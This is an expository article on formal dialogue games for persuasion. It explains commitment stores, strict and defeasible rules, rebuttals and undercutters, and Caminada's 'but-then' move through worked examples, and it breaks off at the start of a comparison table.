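# Dialogue games for defeasible argument: commitment stores, but-then statements and forced inconsistency

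## Commitments, defeasible rules and two ways to attack an argument

A formal dialogue game is a set of rules for an argument between two parties. The rules specify which moves a party may make (claim something, ask why, concede, retract), when it may make them, and how the dispute ends. Philosophers use these games to analyse everyday argument, and computer scientists use them to design protocols for software agents to exchange reasons.

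A listener can test a claim by asking for reasons or by pointing out its consequences. Suppose a speaker predicts a tax relief next year. A sceptical listener who asks for reasons hears that the politicians promised it. The listener can instead point out that in the present economy a tax relief means a budget deficit, and a deficit means a fine from Brussels. Martin Caminada observed in *On the formalization Socratic dialogue* that the established games, such as Charles Hamblin's H and J. D. MacKenzie's DC, concentrate on asking for reasons. But lawyers in cross-examination, critical interviewers and the Socrates of Plato's dialogues all confront people with consequences, so Caminada added a move for this, "but-then". The move depends on commitments and on defeasible rules, which hold normally but not always.

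### Who argues, and what binds them

In a 1995 book on commitment, Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues into six types: persuasion, negotiation, inquiry, deliberation, information seeking and the quarrel. The dialogue games described here belong to persuasion, which starts from a conflict between points of view. The proponent (P) puts forward the main claim, and the opponent (O) tests it. Walton and Krabbe classified Socratic questioning as information seeking. In his doctoral thesis, *For the Sake of the Argument* (2004), Caminada classified it as persuasion instead, arguing that the questioner mainly wants to convince the other party that its beliefs are wrong.

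In the most elementary dispute, as Krabbe (1999) describes it in *Retraction*, the proponent is committed to a thesis, while the opponent is committed only to doubting it, not to denying it. An opponent who doubts the tax relief does not have to prove that taxes will stay where they are. The dispute can end successfully only if one of the two changes its attitude, for instance if the proponent gives up the thesis.

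A commitment is a statement that a party has publicly taken on and must defend if someone challenges it. The notation C_P(x) means that P is committed to x, and C_O(x) means that O is. Walton and Krabbe treat this kind of commitment as a duty to act, in this case to defend the statement. A commitment is a party's official point of view, which may differ from what the party believes. For example, a liar is committed to a statement without believing it, while a lawyer who privately thinks a client is guilty, but does not say so in court, believes something without being committed to it.

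A game based on commitments is practical because neither party can observe the other's beliefs, but both have heard what the other said. *Belief, Rationality And The "Jurisdiction Of Argumentation"* (2010) takes up David Godden's criticism that the accounts of Hamblin and of Walton and Krabbe pay too little attention to how argument ought to change belief. We ordinarily expect people who concede a point to think differently afterwards, but nothing in a record of commitments requires this. The criticism seems fair. Such a game can show that a party's public position is contradictory and therefore untenable, but not what the party privately thinks.

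### Strict and defeasible rules

An argument, in this literature, is a chain of rules that leads from premises to a conclusion. A strict rule, written a → b, means that if a is true, then b is true without exception. A defeasible rule, written a ⇒ b, means that if a is true, then b is normally true. In the standard example, "penguins do not fly" is a strict rule and "birds fly" is a defeasible one. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird may infer that Tweety flies, but has to take the inference back on hearing that Tweety is also a penguin. Prakken (2018), in the textbook chapter *Argument*, explains that anyone who accepts the conditions of a strict rule must accept its conclusion no matter what, while anyone who accepts the conditions of a defeasible rule must accept its conclusion only as long as there is no good reason against it.

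Defeasible and deductive arguments differ most clearly when a conclusion has to be given up. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock describes someone who sees a number of white swans, infers that all swans are white, and then sees a black swan on a trip to Australia. This person must give up the general conclusion but has no reason to doubt that the earlier swans were white. In a deductive argument, anyone who gives up the conclusion must also give up a premise. This difference matters for any method that leads speakers from a claim to an unwelcome consequence, because if one of the steps is defeasible, a speaker may be able to keep the claim and reject the consequence.

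Pollock argues that people could not get through a day without defeasible rules, so it would be a mistake to regard them as a sloppy substitute for logic. In one of his examples, you stand between two clock towers, read 2:45 on the first, turn round, read 2:45 on the second, and report that the clocks agree. You have assumed that the first clock did not jump while you were turning your head. Everyone makes this assumption, although logic does not guarantee it.

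Defeasible rules cannot simply be contraposed. Men usually have no beard, but, as Prakken points out, it is a fallacy to conclude that people with beards are usually not men. The same inference is valid for a strict rule, so if no penguin flies, then whatever flies is not a penguin.

### The red object

Pollock distinguished two ways of defeating a defeasible argument, developing an idea of Roderick Chisholm's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* recounts. Caminada illustrates them with an object, o, that John says looks red. The argument that it is red takes two defeasible steps:

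- Says(John, Looks(o, red)) ⇒ Looks(o, red)
- Looks(o, red) ⇒ Is(o, red)

If John says that the object looks red, then normally it does look red, and if it looks red, then normally it is red. Now Mary reports that the object looks blue. Her report supports an argument of three steps. The first two have the same form as John's, with blue in place of red, and lead from what Mary says to Is(o, blue). The third is a strict rule:

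- Is(o, blue) → ¬Is(o, red)

The sign ¬ means "not". Mary's argument ends in the opposite of John's conclusion, and this kind of attack is called a rebuttal. Anyone who wants to resist her argument has to attack one of its first two steps, because the third allows no exceptions.

Suzy reports something else, namely that a red light is shining on the object. If she says so, then normally it is so, and from there a second defeasible rule leads to an attack on John's argument:

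- Illuminated(o, red_light) ⇒ ¬[Looks(o, red) ⇒ Is(o, red)]

The expression in square brackets is one of John's own rules, and the negation in front of it means that the rule does not apply in this case. This second form of attack is called an undercutter.

Suzy's report takes away the value of the object's appearance as a sign of its colour, but it is not evidence that the object is some other colour, since white and red balls both look red under a red lamp. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) places the problem in the connection between "looks red" and "is red", because the observer now has a reason to doubt that the object would look red only if it were red.

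A rebuttal threatens every defeasible argument for the conclusion it denies, while an undercutter threatens only the inference it targets. Suppose a shop catalogue in the example also lists the object as red. Mary's report counts against the catalogue as well as against John, because she concludes that the object is not red. Suzy's report does not count against the catalogue, because a printed entry does not depend on the lighting.

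The two attacks also differ in how they succeed. John's and Mary's reports rebut each other, so someone has to weigh them. In the framework Prakken presents, a rebuttal fails if the argument it attacks is stronger, so John's report could outweigh Mary's if he was careful and she was careless. An undercutter needs no such comparison, because it states an exception to the rule. John's supporters would have to attack Suzy's argument itself, perhaps by showing that she was never in the room, rather than insist that John has good eyesight.

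### Arguments that defeat themselves, and arguments that survive

Someone who trusted both John and Mary could combine their rules into one argument containing both Is(o, red) and ¬Is(o, red). An argument that attacks itself, for instance by containing a statement and its negation, is self-defeating. Such arguments need special treatment because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Without it, the contradiction about the red object could be used to attack a sound argument about the weather. The system that Caminada works with in his thesis prevents this by letting even an empty argument, one with no steps, defeat a self-defeating one. Pollock's later theory reaches a similar result. Koons (2021), in *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning*, lists among the theory's consequences that anything self-defeating has the status "defeated outright".

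When arguments attack one another, deciding which to accept requires a rule. Grounded semantics, which Phan Minh Dung defined in 1995, is a cautious one. It first accepts the arguments that nothing defeats, then repeatedly adds every argument whose defeaters are all defeated by arguments already accepted, until there are none left to add.

Pollock's swans supply an example with three arguments:

- A: the swans observed so far were white, so all swans are white.
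- B: Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, so not all of them are.
- C: Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent, so Herbert's word is no reason to believe B's conclusion.

A and B rebut each other. C undercuts B but does not rebut it, since Herbert might be incompetent and still be right by accident. In the first round, grounded semantics accepts only C, which has no defeater. In the second round it adds A, because C defeats B, A's only defeater. Simon's argument therefore restores the conclusion about swans without making any claim about swans. A third round adds nothing, so A and C are accepted and B is rejected.

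Without Simon, A and B defeat each other if they are equally strong. No argument is then free of defeaters, so the first round accepts nothing and the procedure stops with an empty set. More permissive rules exist, such as what Prakken describes as preferred semantics, which would treat A and B as two tenable alternatives. For questions of fact, the cautious answer of accepting neither seems right. If one reliable friend tells you that it is raining and another tells you that it is not, Pollock thinks you should believe neither until you know more, and it would be irrational to pick a side on a whim.

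### Whole arguments and arguments on request

In the last few paragraphs, the arguments were complete from the start, as they are in some dialogue games. In one game that matches grounded semantics, the proponent states an entire argument, the opponent replies with an entire argument that defeats it, and they take turns until one has no reply and loses. The proponent has stricter rules than the opponent, because each of its replies must defeat the opponent's last argument without being defeated by it in return, and it may not repeat an argument. Caminada proves in his thesis that the proponent has a winning strategy for an argument exactly when grounded semantics accepts that argument.

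In ordinary conversation, people seldom state a whole argument at once. They give it in pieces, as the other party asks for them. Caminada illustrates this with the tax relief example. The whole argument consists of the premise that the politicians made a promise (pmp) and the rule pmp ⇒ tr, which leads from the promise to the tax relief (tr). In a move-by-move game, P first claims only tr. O asks why. P answers with a "because" move, stating both the promise and the rule, and O concedes. If O had conceded at once, P would not have mentioned the promise.

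The thesis shows a slightly larger dispute in both formats. With whole arguments, it takes two moves. P argues from a to b to c, and O argues from d to e to the denial of b. The same dispute takes nine turns when it is unrolled, as the parties claim, question, answer and finally retract. There P never mentions a, because O attacks b as soon as it appears.

The choice of format can decide who wins, as Prakken shows with an example in which Paul wants to persuade Olga of q. Paul has a two-step argument, from r to p and from p to q, but he states only the second step, hoping that Olga will grant p so that he need not defend r. Olga asks why p. Paul has to give r as his reason, Olga replies with information that counts against r, and Paul withdraws both r and q. If Olga had been more trusting, she would have conceded at once, since she had no argument of her own against p, and the two would have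 agreed on a conclusion that their combined information does not support. Prakken calls a protocol sound if the parties can only end by accepting what their combined information justifies.

In a dialogue game of this kind, a party's argument consists only of the statements it has made so far, some of which it may have withdrawn. The players therefore need a public record, called the commitment store, of what each of them is currently bound to defend.

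## How a commitment store is kept during a dialogue

Each party in a dialogue game has its own commitment store, and the rules specify what each move adds to or removes from the stores. In *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005), both stores start empty. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006), a review of the main games, adds the condition that the new stores depend only on the latest move and on the stores just before it. The stores can therefore be updated without a record of earlier moves.

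### What each move does

Most games use much the same moves under different names. Prakken, for instance, uses "since" or "argue" for the move Caminada calls "because". The table lists the rules of Prakken's 2005 "liberal" protocol, which gives the parties considerable freedom.

| Move | Who may make it, and when | Effect on the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|
| claim x | P, to open the dialogue | adds x |
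| why x | the other party, after a claim of x or an argument with x as a premise | none |
| because (an argument for x) | the party that has to answer "why x"; also either party, against an argument of the other's that the new one defeats | adds the premises and the conclusion |
| concede x | the other party, after a claim of x or an argument that contains x as a premise or conclusion | adds x |
| retract x | the party that has to answer "why x" | removes x |

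No move in the table changes the hearer's store. P cannot commit O to a statement by claiming it, because O becomes committed only by conceding it. A why question changes neither store, so an opponent who only asks questions never has anything to defend.

Prakken adds a few rules of order. P makes one opening move, O replies, and from then on either may speak. Neither may reply to its own moves or give the same reply to the same move twice. A party that has conceded a point cannot later attack that point in reply to the same move.

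### The tax relief dialogue, move by move

Caminada uses the short dialogue about the politicians' promise to show how commitments arise. As before, tr stands for the tax relief and pmp for the promise.

| Turn | Move | P's store | O's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P: claim tr | tr | empty |
| 2 | O: why tr | tr | empty |
| 3 | P: because pmp ⇒ tr | tr, pmp | empty |
| 4 | O: concede tr | tr, pmp | tr |

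At the end, both parties are committed to the tax relief, but only P is committed to the promise. A concession covers only the statement it names, and O has conceded the conclusion but not the reason for it. In a similar dialogue in Caminada's thesis, O concedes both, and both enter O's store.

In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the stores also determine who wins. The proponent wins as soon as the opponent concedes the main claim, and the opponent wins as soon as the proponent retracts it, so P wins at turn 4. Before that point, the stores are a poor guide to how the dispute is going. They are the same after turn 2 as after turn 1, even though O's question at turn 2 is still unanswered.

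Prakken's 2005 framework tracks this separately. Every move after the first replies to an earlier move by the other party, either attacking it or surrendering to it. A move is "in" if the other party has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is "out"; otherwise it is "out". P is currently winning whenever the opening claim is in. In the tax relief dialogue, the claim is in after turn 1, out after turn 2, in after turn 3, and settled by the concession at turn 4. A stubborn party can therefore lose without ever giving in. However, a party can still ask "why" about every new premise, and Prakken acknowledges that a player can filibuster in this way.

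Unlike the dialogue about tax relief, another of Prakken's examples contains a retraction. Paul claims that his car is safe, because it has an airbag. Olga concedes that it has an airbag but denies that the car is safe, because newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause. Paul concedes that newspapers have reported this, but replies that they are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then points out that the car has a very high top speed, and Paul retracts his claim that it is safe.

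Only the claim about safety leaves Paul's store. He is still committed to the claims that the car has an airbag, that the newspaper reports exist, and that newspapers are unreliable. This seems right, since he might well still believe all three, and Olga can hold him to them if they turn to another subject. Her store contains the claims about the airbag, the newspaper reports and the high speed, and the conclusion that the car is not safe.

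### Hamblin and the meaning of silence

Charles Hamblin built his game H, the Why-Because System with Questions, for his 1970 book *Fallacies*. In *Dialogical Argumentation*, Lodder (1998) believes that it was the first game to use commitments and to let players retract them. Two players, White and Black, take turns, and each has a commitment store that contains the axioms of the logical language from the start. The players can make a statement, declare "no commitment" to one, ask a yes-or-no question, ask for a reason, or ask the other player to resolve a contradiction.

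This list contains no move for conceding. As Caminada explains, a player in H who hears a claim and raises no doubt or objection automatically becomes committed to it, so silence counts as consent. Mackenzie's game also uses this principle. Lodder gives two reasons for it: it saves time, because players do not have to announce every point of agreement, and it resembles ordinary conversation, where people usually speak up if they disagree. However, the record does not show whether a silent player agreed or was not paying attention.

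Hamblin also restricted the answers to a request for reasons. Walton (2011), in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, lists three permitted replies to "Why A?": asserting A, declaring that one has no commitment to A, or stating some B together with the conditional "if B, then A". Walton points out that the usual burden of proof obliges a challenged party to support its claim, whereas in H the party can reply by merely asserting A.

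In H, P can defend the tax relief with a reason only by stating both the promise and the conditional that connects it to the relief. The connection therefore becomes a separate commitment, whereas in Caminada's table it appears in neither store. Hamblin considered also requiring reasons to consist of statements to which both players are already committed, but called this rule "unnecessarily strong". It would have prevented P from mentioning the promise until O had accepted it.

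### Mackenzie's DC

Mackenzie's *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems* (1979) sets out DC, a variant of Hamblin's game in which the stores start empty and each player makes one move per turn. According to Prakken's review, later writers often claim to base their work on DC but usually take only some of its moves, and DC's commitment rules are quite unusual. A claim goes into the hearer's store as well as the speaker's, and the hearer can remove it only by challenging it. If a player supports one claim with another, the conditional that links them also enters both stores. A challenge itself goes into the store of the player who makes it.

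Under these rules, the first three turns of the tax relief dialogue produce quite different stores. DC uses ordinary logic and has no defeasible rules, so the connection between the promise and the relief now has the arrow of a strict rule.

| Turn | Move | P's store | O's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P: claim tr | tr | tr |
| 2 | O: why tr | tr | why tr |
| 3 | P: claim pmp | tr, pmp, pmp → tr | why tr, pmp, pmp → tr |

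O has only asked a question but is now committed to the promise and the conditional. To avoid this, O would have to challenge them.

The recorded challenge prevents P from arguing in a circle. A player may not claim a statement if the other player's store contains a challenge to it. If O then asks why P believes that the politicians made a promise, P cannot answer that there will be tax relief, because O's store contains "why tr".

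### What "resolve" does

After turn 3, O is committed to the promise and to the conditional, but not to the tax relief. DC allows this because a store need not contain the consequences of its contents. Lodder explains that players cannot be aware of everything that follows from what they have said, especially when the consequences are remote. A player can even be committed to p, to "if p, then q" and to not-q at the same time.

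Mackenzie's "resolve" move lets a player demand that the other resolve such gaps and conflicts. In the tax relief dialogue, suppose O repeats the question "why tr" at turn 4. Two of O's commitments already imply tr, so P can demand a resolution. O must then either claim tr or retract one of the two. O can say that the politicians made no promise, or that a promise does not guarantee anything, but cannot keep both commitments and still ask for a reason.

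The move works only for what Mackenzie called immediate consequences. In Prakken's example, p, p → q and q → r together immediately imply q, but not r. A player who wants the opponent to accept r therefore has to obtain q first. Once q is in the opponent's store, r is an immediate consequence, and another demand can obtain it. The opponent can retract a commitment at each stage.

Caminada works through the same use of "resolve" with explicit concessions instead of silent ones. P claims p. O concedes p and puts forward the conditional from p to q, which P concedes. O then claims q, P asks why, and O replies with "resolve", pointing out that p and the conditional imply q. P concedes q. To get this concession, O has had to commit to p, the conditional and q, and take on the burden of defending the conditional. The but-then move was designed partly to let the questioner avoid these commitments.

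A player can also use "resolve" to force the other to repair a contradiction. In Prakken's reconstruction of the car dialogue under Mackenzie's rules, Paul claims that the car is safe, and Olga then claims that it is not. Her claim enters his store as well, so he is committed to both statements. He immediately asks her why the car is not safe, which removes her claim from his store. If he had talked about something else, Olga could have demanded a resolution, and Paul would have had to retract one of them.

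Hamblin's version of the move, as Walton describes it, served only this second purpose. Players used it to ask someone committed to both A and not-A to clarify his position, because Hamblin wanted to model Socratic discussions.

Lodder writes that the rules of DC forbid an immediate contradiction, such as p and not-p, in a store, but Prakken and Caminada describe stores that may be inconsistent until someone demands a repair. Their reading seems more plausible, because a repair move would be less useful if immediate contradictions could never arise.

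### Assertions, concessions and the dark side

In their 1995 book, Walton and Krabbe defined two games of persuasion. In rigorous persuasion dialogue (RPD), the parties discuss what their commitments logically imply, much as the players in dialogue logic test whether a conclusion follows from a fixed set of statements. In permissive persuasion dialogue (PPD), the parties explore and challenge each other's views, so PPD is closer to the disputes about the tax relief and the car.

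Prakken describes how PPD divides each party's commitments into three kinds:

- **Assertions** are the party's initial claims and the premises of its arguments. The party has to defend them if challenged.
- **Concessions** are statements that it has accepted from the other party. It does not have to defend them, but the other party can use them against it.
- **Dark-side commitments** are hidden views that the party brings to the dialogue, often without being aware of them. They stay the same throughout.

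In Caminada's table, the tax relief appears in the same way in both stores, although P put it forward and O only went along with it. PPD would record it as an assertion of P's and a concession of O's, so if a third person asked for proof, P would have to provide it. A party can also become obliged to defend a statement it had only conceded. In an example of Prakken's, White concedes a statement j that Black has used as a premise, and then uses j in an argument of his own. White has to defend j only from that point on. Black would have to retract j before challenging it, because Black is committed to it too.

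Dark-side commitments explain why people under Socratic questioning discover that they held a view they had never stated. But they are hard to build into a protocol because nobody can record a commitment that even its holder is unaware of, so Prakken leaves them out of his analysis. They also mean that an observer cannot always tell from the public record alone whether a move is legal.

PPD contains Mackenzie's "resolve" for inconsistent commitments. It also has a rule that applies automatically when a party's commitments imply something the other party has asserted, and requires the first party to concede the assertion or retract one of the commitments that imply it. In the same example, White asserts a. Black has conceded f and asserted j, and now concedes White's conditional "if f and j, then a". These three commitments imply a, so Black has to act in the same turn, and he retracts f.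 A party may not retract a statement that the rest of their store still implies.

This rule causes trouble when people reason with exceptions. Olga accepts that Paul's car has an airbag, and might well accept that cars with airbags are usually safe. PPD records the connection as a plain conditional, "if it has an airbag, it is safe". If she concedes that conditional, she must also concede that the car is safe. If she challenges it, she asks Paul to defend a generalisation that she may not want to dispute. She wants to say that this car is an exception, but Prakken finds that PPD has no natural way to express this.

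### DiaLaw and the search of Tyrell

Arno Lodder developed DiaLaw as a model of legal justification in which a player can claim, question, accept or withdraw a sentence. In *DiaLaw*, Lodder (1999) holds that only agreement between the participants can justify a statement, so silence is not enough. Both players become committed to a sentence only when one has claimed it and the other has explicitly accepted it.

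Accepting a statement in DiaLaw also commits a player to very little. In one of Lodder's dialogues, player A argues that John should not get sickness benefit because he is lazy. Player B accepts that John is lazy, but this does not commit B to the view that laziness is a reason to refuse the benefit. When A adds the rule that lazy people should not get it, B asks why, and A withdraws the rule because he has no answer. In DC, A would have become committed to the connection between laziness and benefit just by giving laziness as a reason.

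The way DiaLaw handles withdrawal is more unusual. Caminada illustrates it with a case in which police officers searched a man called Tyrell at a football game and found marijuana. Tyrell was not a suspect, but he was on probation and had agreed to submit to searches at any time. The dispute involves four statements:

- N: the search was not allowed.
- R: the fact that Tyrell was not a suspect is a reason for N.
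- W: this reason outweighs the reasons against N, of which there are none so far.
- B: the fact that he was on probation is a reason why the search was allowed.

| Turn | Move | P's store | O's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P: claim N | N | empty |
| 2 | O: question N | N | empty |
| 3 | P: claim R | N, R | empty |
| 4 | O: accept R | N, R | R |
| 5 | P: claim W | N, R, W | R |
| 6 | O: claim B | N, R, W | R, B |
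| 7 | P: withdraw N | R | R |

At turn 7, P withdraws only N, but W and B disappear as well. In DiaLaw, a withdrawal deletes the withdrawn claim and every disagreement that has arisen since the player made that claim. Only P was committed to W and only O to B, so both statements count as disagreements. R remains because the players agreed on it.

Caminada justifies this rule on the grounds that the disagreements concerned an issue the players have now settled. The rule keeps the stores short, but it also deletes information. O's statement about the probation persuaded P to give up, and O never withdrew it. If the probation becomes relevant again, O has to claim it a second time. Under Prakken's rules, P's retraction would have removed only N. Applying DiaLaw's rule also requires a record of when each claim was made, not just the current list of commitments.

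### Whether a party is bound to what follows

Hamblin's definition of commitment, which Walton quotes from a 1971 paper, included more than what a speaker says or agrees to. A speaker was also committed to a statement if he had accepted others "from which it clearly follows". We often hold people to such consequences in ordinary life. For example, a shopkeeper who says that everything in the window is half price, and that the lamp is in the window, cannot reasonably deny that the lamp is half price.

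A game could enforce this by closing each store under logical consequence, which means adding everything that follows from its contents. One of Hamblin's 1971 systems did so, but Lodder considers this strict form of commitment not very useful for modelling everyday discussions. People do not see all the consequences of their statements, and nobody could write them all down, because even a single statement has infinitely many.

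Keeping the store closed under logical consequence also causes a problem in any game where a questioner tries to expose contradictions. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a closed store that contained one would contain every statement in the language, and the players could no longer tell from it which statements had caused the contradiction.

Mackenzie left the consequences of a party's commitments out of the store until someone asks for them, and then insisted only on the immediate ones. Caminada takes a similar view in his thesis. He considers it reasonable that a party committed to x and to "if x, then y" should also be committed to y, and that nobody should be committed to a contradiction, but he treats both as standards that a party can temporarily violate. A party that does not repair the violation risks losing the dialogue. Walton and Krabbe likewise held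 that an inconsistent position should be legal, though it may make a party lose the game or force it to retract something.

Some games are stricter about contradictions. Prakken's review mentions a rule from his 2000 system that requires each move to leave the speaker's commitments consistent. Under this rule, a respondent in Socratic questioning could never make the concession that completes a contradiction. For studying such questioning, it seems better to let the contradiction into the store and ask what the respondent should do about it.

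These rules work well for consequences that follow without exception, but the step from a promise to tax relief allows exceptions. O could accept that the politicians made the promise and that politicians normally keep such promises, and still doubt the relief because the government has since fallen. Neither automatic closure nor "resolve" would commit O to the relief, because it does not strictly follow from what O has accepted.

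## The but-then move and the commitment it attributes

To hold someone to a consequence that only normally follows, a party needs a move that puts the consequence to the other side and leaves room for an exception. Caminada (2006), in *A formal account of Socratic-style argumentation*, writes this move as

but-then φ1 ∧ … ∧ φn ⇒ ψ

The sign ∧ means "and", so the consequence ψ may follow from one statement or from several together. O may make the move only if P is already committed to every statement to the left of the arrow. O can therefore say "but-then tr ⇒ bd", where bd stands for a budget deficit, only after P has claimed the tax relief.

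The move commits O to the statement that P is committed to ψ, written C_O(C_P(ψ)). Caminada calls this a nested commitment because it is a commitment about the other party's commitment. The move does not change P's store, and P becomes committed to ψ, written C_P(ψ), only by conceding it. O makes the move to obtain this concession, and can repeat it with further consequences until P's commitments are plainly inconsistent.

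Caminada wanted to clarify the concepts and left a fully defined dialogue system for Socratic reasoning to future research. His definition therefore specifies when O may make the but-then move and how it changes the commitment stores, but does not list every reply P may give.

### The second tax relief dialogue

In the first tax relief dialogue, O asks for a reason, hears about the politicians' promise and concedes. In the second, O never asks for one. Here fb stands for the fine from Brussels.

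| Turn | Move | P's store | O's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P: claim tr | tr | empty |
| 2 | O: but-then tr ⇒ bd | tr | C_P(bd) |
| 3 | P: concede bd | tr, bd | C_P(bd) |
| 4 | O: but-then bd ⇒ fb | tr, bd | C_P(bd), C_P(fb) |
| 5 | P: concede fb | tr, bd, fb | C_P(bd), C_P(fb) |
| 6 | O: but-then fb ⇒ ¬tr | tr, bd, fb | C_P(bd), C_P(fb), C_P(¬tr) |
| 7 | P: concede ¬tr | tr, bd, fb, ¬tr | C_P(bd), C_P(fb), C_P(¬tr) |

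Caminada stops listing one of O's nested commitments once P has conceded the statement, since P's store then shows it. The table keeps these entries so the two stores are easy to compare.

P ends with C_P(tr, bd, fb, ¬tr), which contains both the opening claim and its denial, and Caminada counts the dialogue as a win for O. O's store contains no contradiction. Its entries are all about P, and they are all true, because P did concede the deficit, the fine and the failure of the relief. O has not claimed that there will be a deficit or a fine, or even that there will be no tax relief, so O could still say that it has no idea whether Brussels will fine the country.

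After turn 5, P's store was still consistent. A fine normally rules out a tax relief, but the two are not contradictory. Prakken notes that checking the consistency of a party's commitments requires a monotonic logic, in which new information never cancels an earlier conclusion. By that test tr, bd and fb are compatible, and they could all come true if the fine turned out to be small. The explicit denial enters the store only with the concession at turn 7, when O's moves turn the tension between P's statements into an explicit contradiction.

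The last step is the least convincing, because a government might cut taxes in the spring and pay the fine in the autumn, and P would still have been right about the relief. In another version of the dialogue, Caminada has P predict "durable" tax relief, and O replies that the fine would leave no room for it. The fine does count against that claim, but if P predicted only tax relief, P could grant both the deficit and the fine and keep the prediction.

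The stores also omit the rules. P has conceded that there will be a deficit, but neither store contains the rule tr ⇒ bd. Someone who saw only the final stores in Caminada's dialogue could tell that P had contradicted itself, but not how O had led P into the contradiction.

### Why the move is not a question

In everyday speech, O's move might sound like "But from your position, doesn't it follow that there will be a deficit?" Caminada decides that this is not really a question. People who ask a real question usually assume that the other party has information they want, and it is hard to maintain that Socrates questioned people for that reason. Caminada concludes that many of Socrates's remarks only have the form of questions.

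A real question would also commit O to very little. Krabbe points out that even asking a question commits the asker to something. Someone who asks which vegetable you would like, hears "endive", and replies "I don't care: here's some rutabaga" has behaved oddly. But this is only a commitment to take some interest in the answer, and it would give O nothing to defend if P denied that a tax relief leads to a deficit.

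Cross-examiners use real questions as well as disguised ones. In one of Prakken's examples, a witness testifies that the suspect was at home with the witness on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student and whether the day fell in the summer holiday, and the witness says yes to both. The prosecutor then asks whether it isn't true that all students are away during the summer holiday.

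The but-then move fits this exchange well, although Prakken does not analyse it that way. The prosecutor needs the answers to the first two questions because they commit the witness to being a student and to the date. The prosecutor does not ask the last question to get information. In Caminada's notation it would be "but-then student ∧ holiday ⇒ away", which the earlier answers have made legal.

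### Why O does not claim the consequence

If but-then is not a question, it might be a claim. Caminada accepts this, but asks what O is claiming. O cannot simply be claiming ψ, because Socrates avoided committing himself to the statements he got others to accept, and a critical television interviewer need not agree with the statements they lead a guest to make.

If O were claiming the consequences in the second tax relief dialogue, O would be committed to the deficit, the fine and the failure of the relief. P could then ask why there will be a deficit, and O would have to give a reason. But O only mentions a deficit because P has predicted a tax relief, and O may well doubt that prediction. An opponent who only wants to test a claim would have to defend a forecast about the economy.

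### Why the move does not bind P directly

Caminada also rejects the view that O's move immediately commits P to ψ. He finds it odd that one party's utterance creates a commitment for the other and points out that P can sometimes avoid the commitment by arguing that the rule does not apply.

Some games do allow one party to commit the other in this way, and an experiment with one of them supports his objection. Yuan, Moore and Grierson (2003), in *Computational Agents as a Test-Bed to Study the Philosophical Dialogue Model "DE"*, programmed two agents, Simon and Chris, to debate capital punishment under an amended version of Mackenzie's DC. They had the program generate the possible moves at each turn and pick one at random, to expose faults in the rules that people playing by hand might overlook.

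In one transcript, Simon states that capital punishment is acceptable, and Chris states that it is not. Simon then demands that Chris resolve the inconsistency in his commitment store. Chris has not contradicted himself, but the rules of DC have put Simon's statement in Chris's store alongside Chris's own. Yuan and colleagues classify Simon's demand as a straw man fallacy, which means misrepresenting someone's position in order to refute it. In four transcripts, they judged 19 of the 258 legal moves to be fallacious. The rules therefore permit such moves, but because the agents moved at random, these figures don't measure how often people would make them.

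This problem would be worse if a but-then move bound the hearer directly. O could then commit P to a contradiction in a single move, using any rule, however far-fetched, that leads from P's claim to its denial.

### What O does claim

Caminada reads the but-then statement as "If you hold that φ, then you actually also hold that ψ." O is making a claim about P. This fits Walton and Krabbe's view that a commitment is whatever a party has to defend in the dialogue. At turn 2, O has to show that P, having predicted a tax relief, cannot avoid accepting that there will be a deficit, but O does not have to show that there will be one.

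Linguists have also described commitment as something one person attributes to another. In *Explicitness, implicitness and commitment attribution*, Morency, Oswald and de Saussure propose to study how hearers infer what a speaker is committed to, which they treat as part of understanding what the speaker means. A hearer can be more or less confident of such an inference. In the ordinary cooperative conversation they describe, hearers draw these inferences silently, whereas O announces the inference and gives P the chance to dispute it.

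### Captain Haddock in Westminster Abbey

Walton and Krabbe had already discussed a speaker who defends a statement about other people's commitments. Their example, which Caminada takes up in his thesis, comes from the Tintin comics. The detectives Thomson and Thompson doubt Captain Haddock's calculation of the ship's position and show him their own. Haddock tells them they are right, asks them to take off their hats, removes his cap and stands in prayer. When they ask what he means, he explains that according to their calculations they are standing inside Westminster Abbey.

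Haddock does not believe that the ship is in the Abbey. Walton and Krabbe say that he should still defend this thesis if challenged, starting from what the other party has conceded, here the detectives' calculations. Caminada writes WA for the statement that they are inside Westminster Abbey and describes Haddock's commitment as C_H(C_T&T(WA)), so Haddock has to maintain that the detectives are committed to WA. To defend themselves, Thomson and Thompson would have to deny this, perhaps by claiming that he has misread their figures.

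The example contains no defeasible rule. Anyone who accepts a latitude and a longitude must accept the place where they meet on the map, so the detectives cannot reply that their figures normally put a ship inside the Abbey but that today is an exception. Nested commitment is therefore useful even in arguments that allow no exceptions.

The example also shows that the notation relies on the listener to interpret what the speaker means. Haddock says "You are right", and a program that updated the stores mechanically would record this as a concession, committing him to the calculations and so to the position inside the Abbey. The reader knows from the cap and the prayer that he is being ironic. Caminada's dialogues avoid this difficulty because "but-then" and "concede" are separate moves.

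### The minister and the insurance fees

A second example in Caminada's thesis does involve a defeasible rule. A minister predicts that health care waiting lists will be almost gone in two years. A journalist replies that the minister is actually saying that insurance fees will go up, because the government has already decided not to put more money into health care and the minister has promised not to reduce the coverage of the standard insurance. The conclusion of this but-then step normally follows from its three conditions, but not always, since hospitals might, for example, find a cheaper way of working.

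According to Caminada, whether the journalist is now committed to the prediction that fees will go up depends on what the journalist thinks of the minister's original statement. A journalist who expects the cabinet to fall within a few months and most of its plans to fail can mention the fees without predicting an increase. A journalist who agrees that the waiting lists will disappear cannot avoid the commitment in this way.

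Caminada says that the journalist still seems committed at least to the view that the three conditions together are a reason to expect higher fees, and is also claiming that this reason applies to what the minister said. An opponent who uses but-then therefore endorses the connection between the conditions and the consequence, but not the consequence itself. This seems right, since it would be unfair to press the minister with a connection that the journalist considers false. Caminada's dialogues do not record any of this in the speaker's commitment store.

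### Because and but-then

Caminada compares but-then with "because" in four respects.

| | Because | But-then |
|---|---|---|
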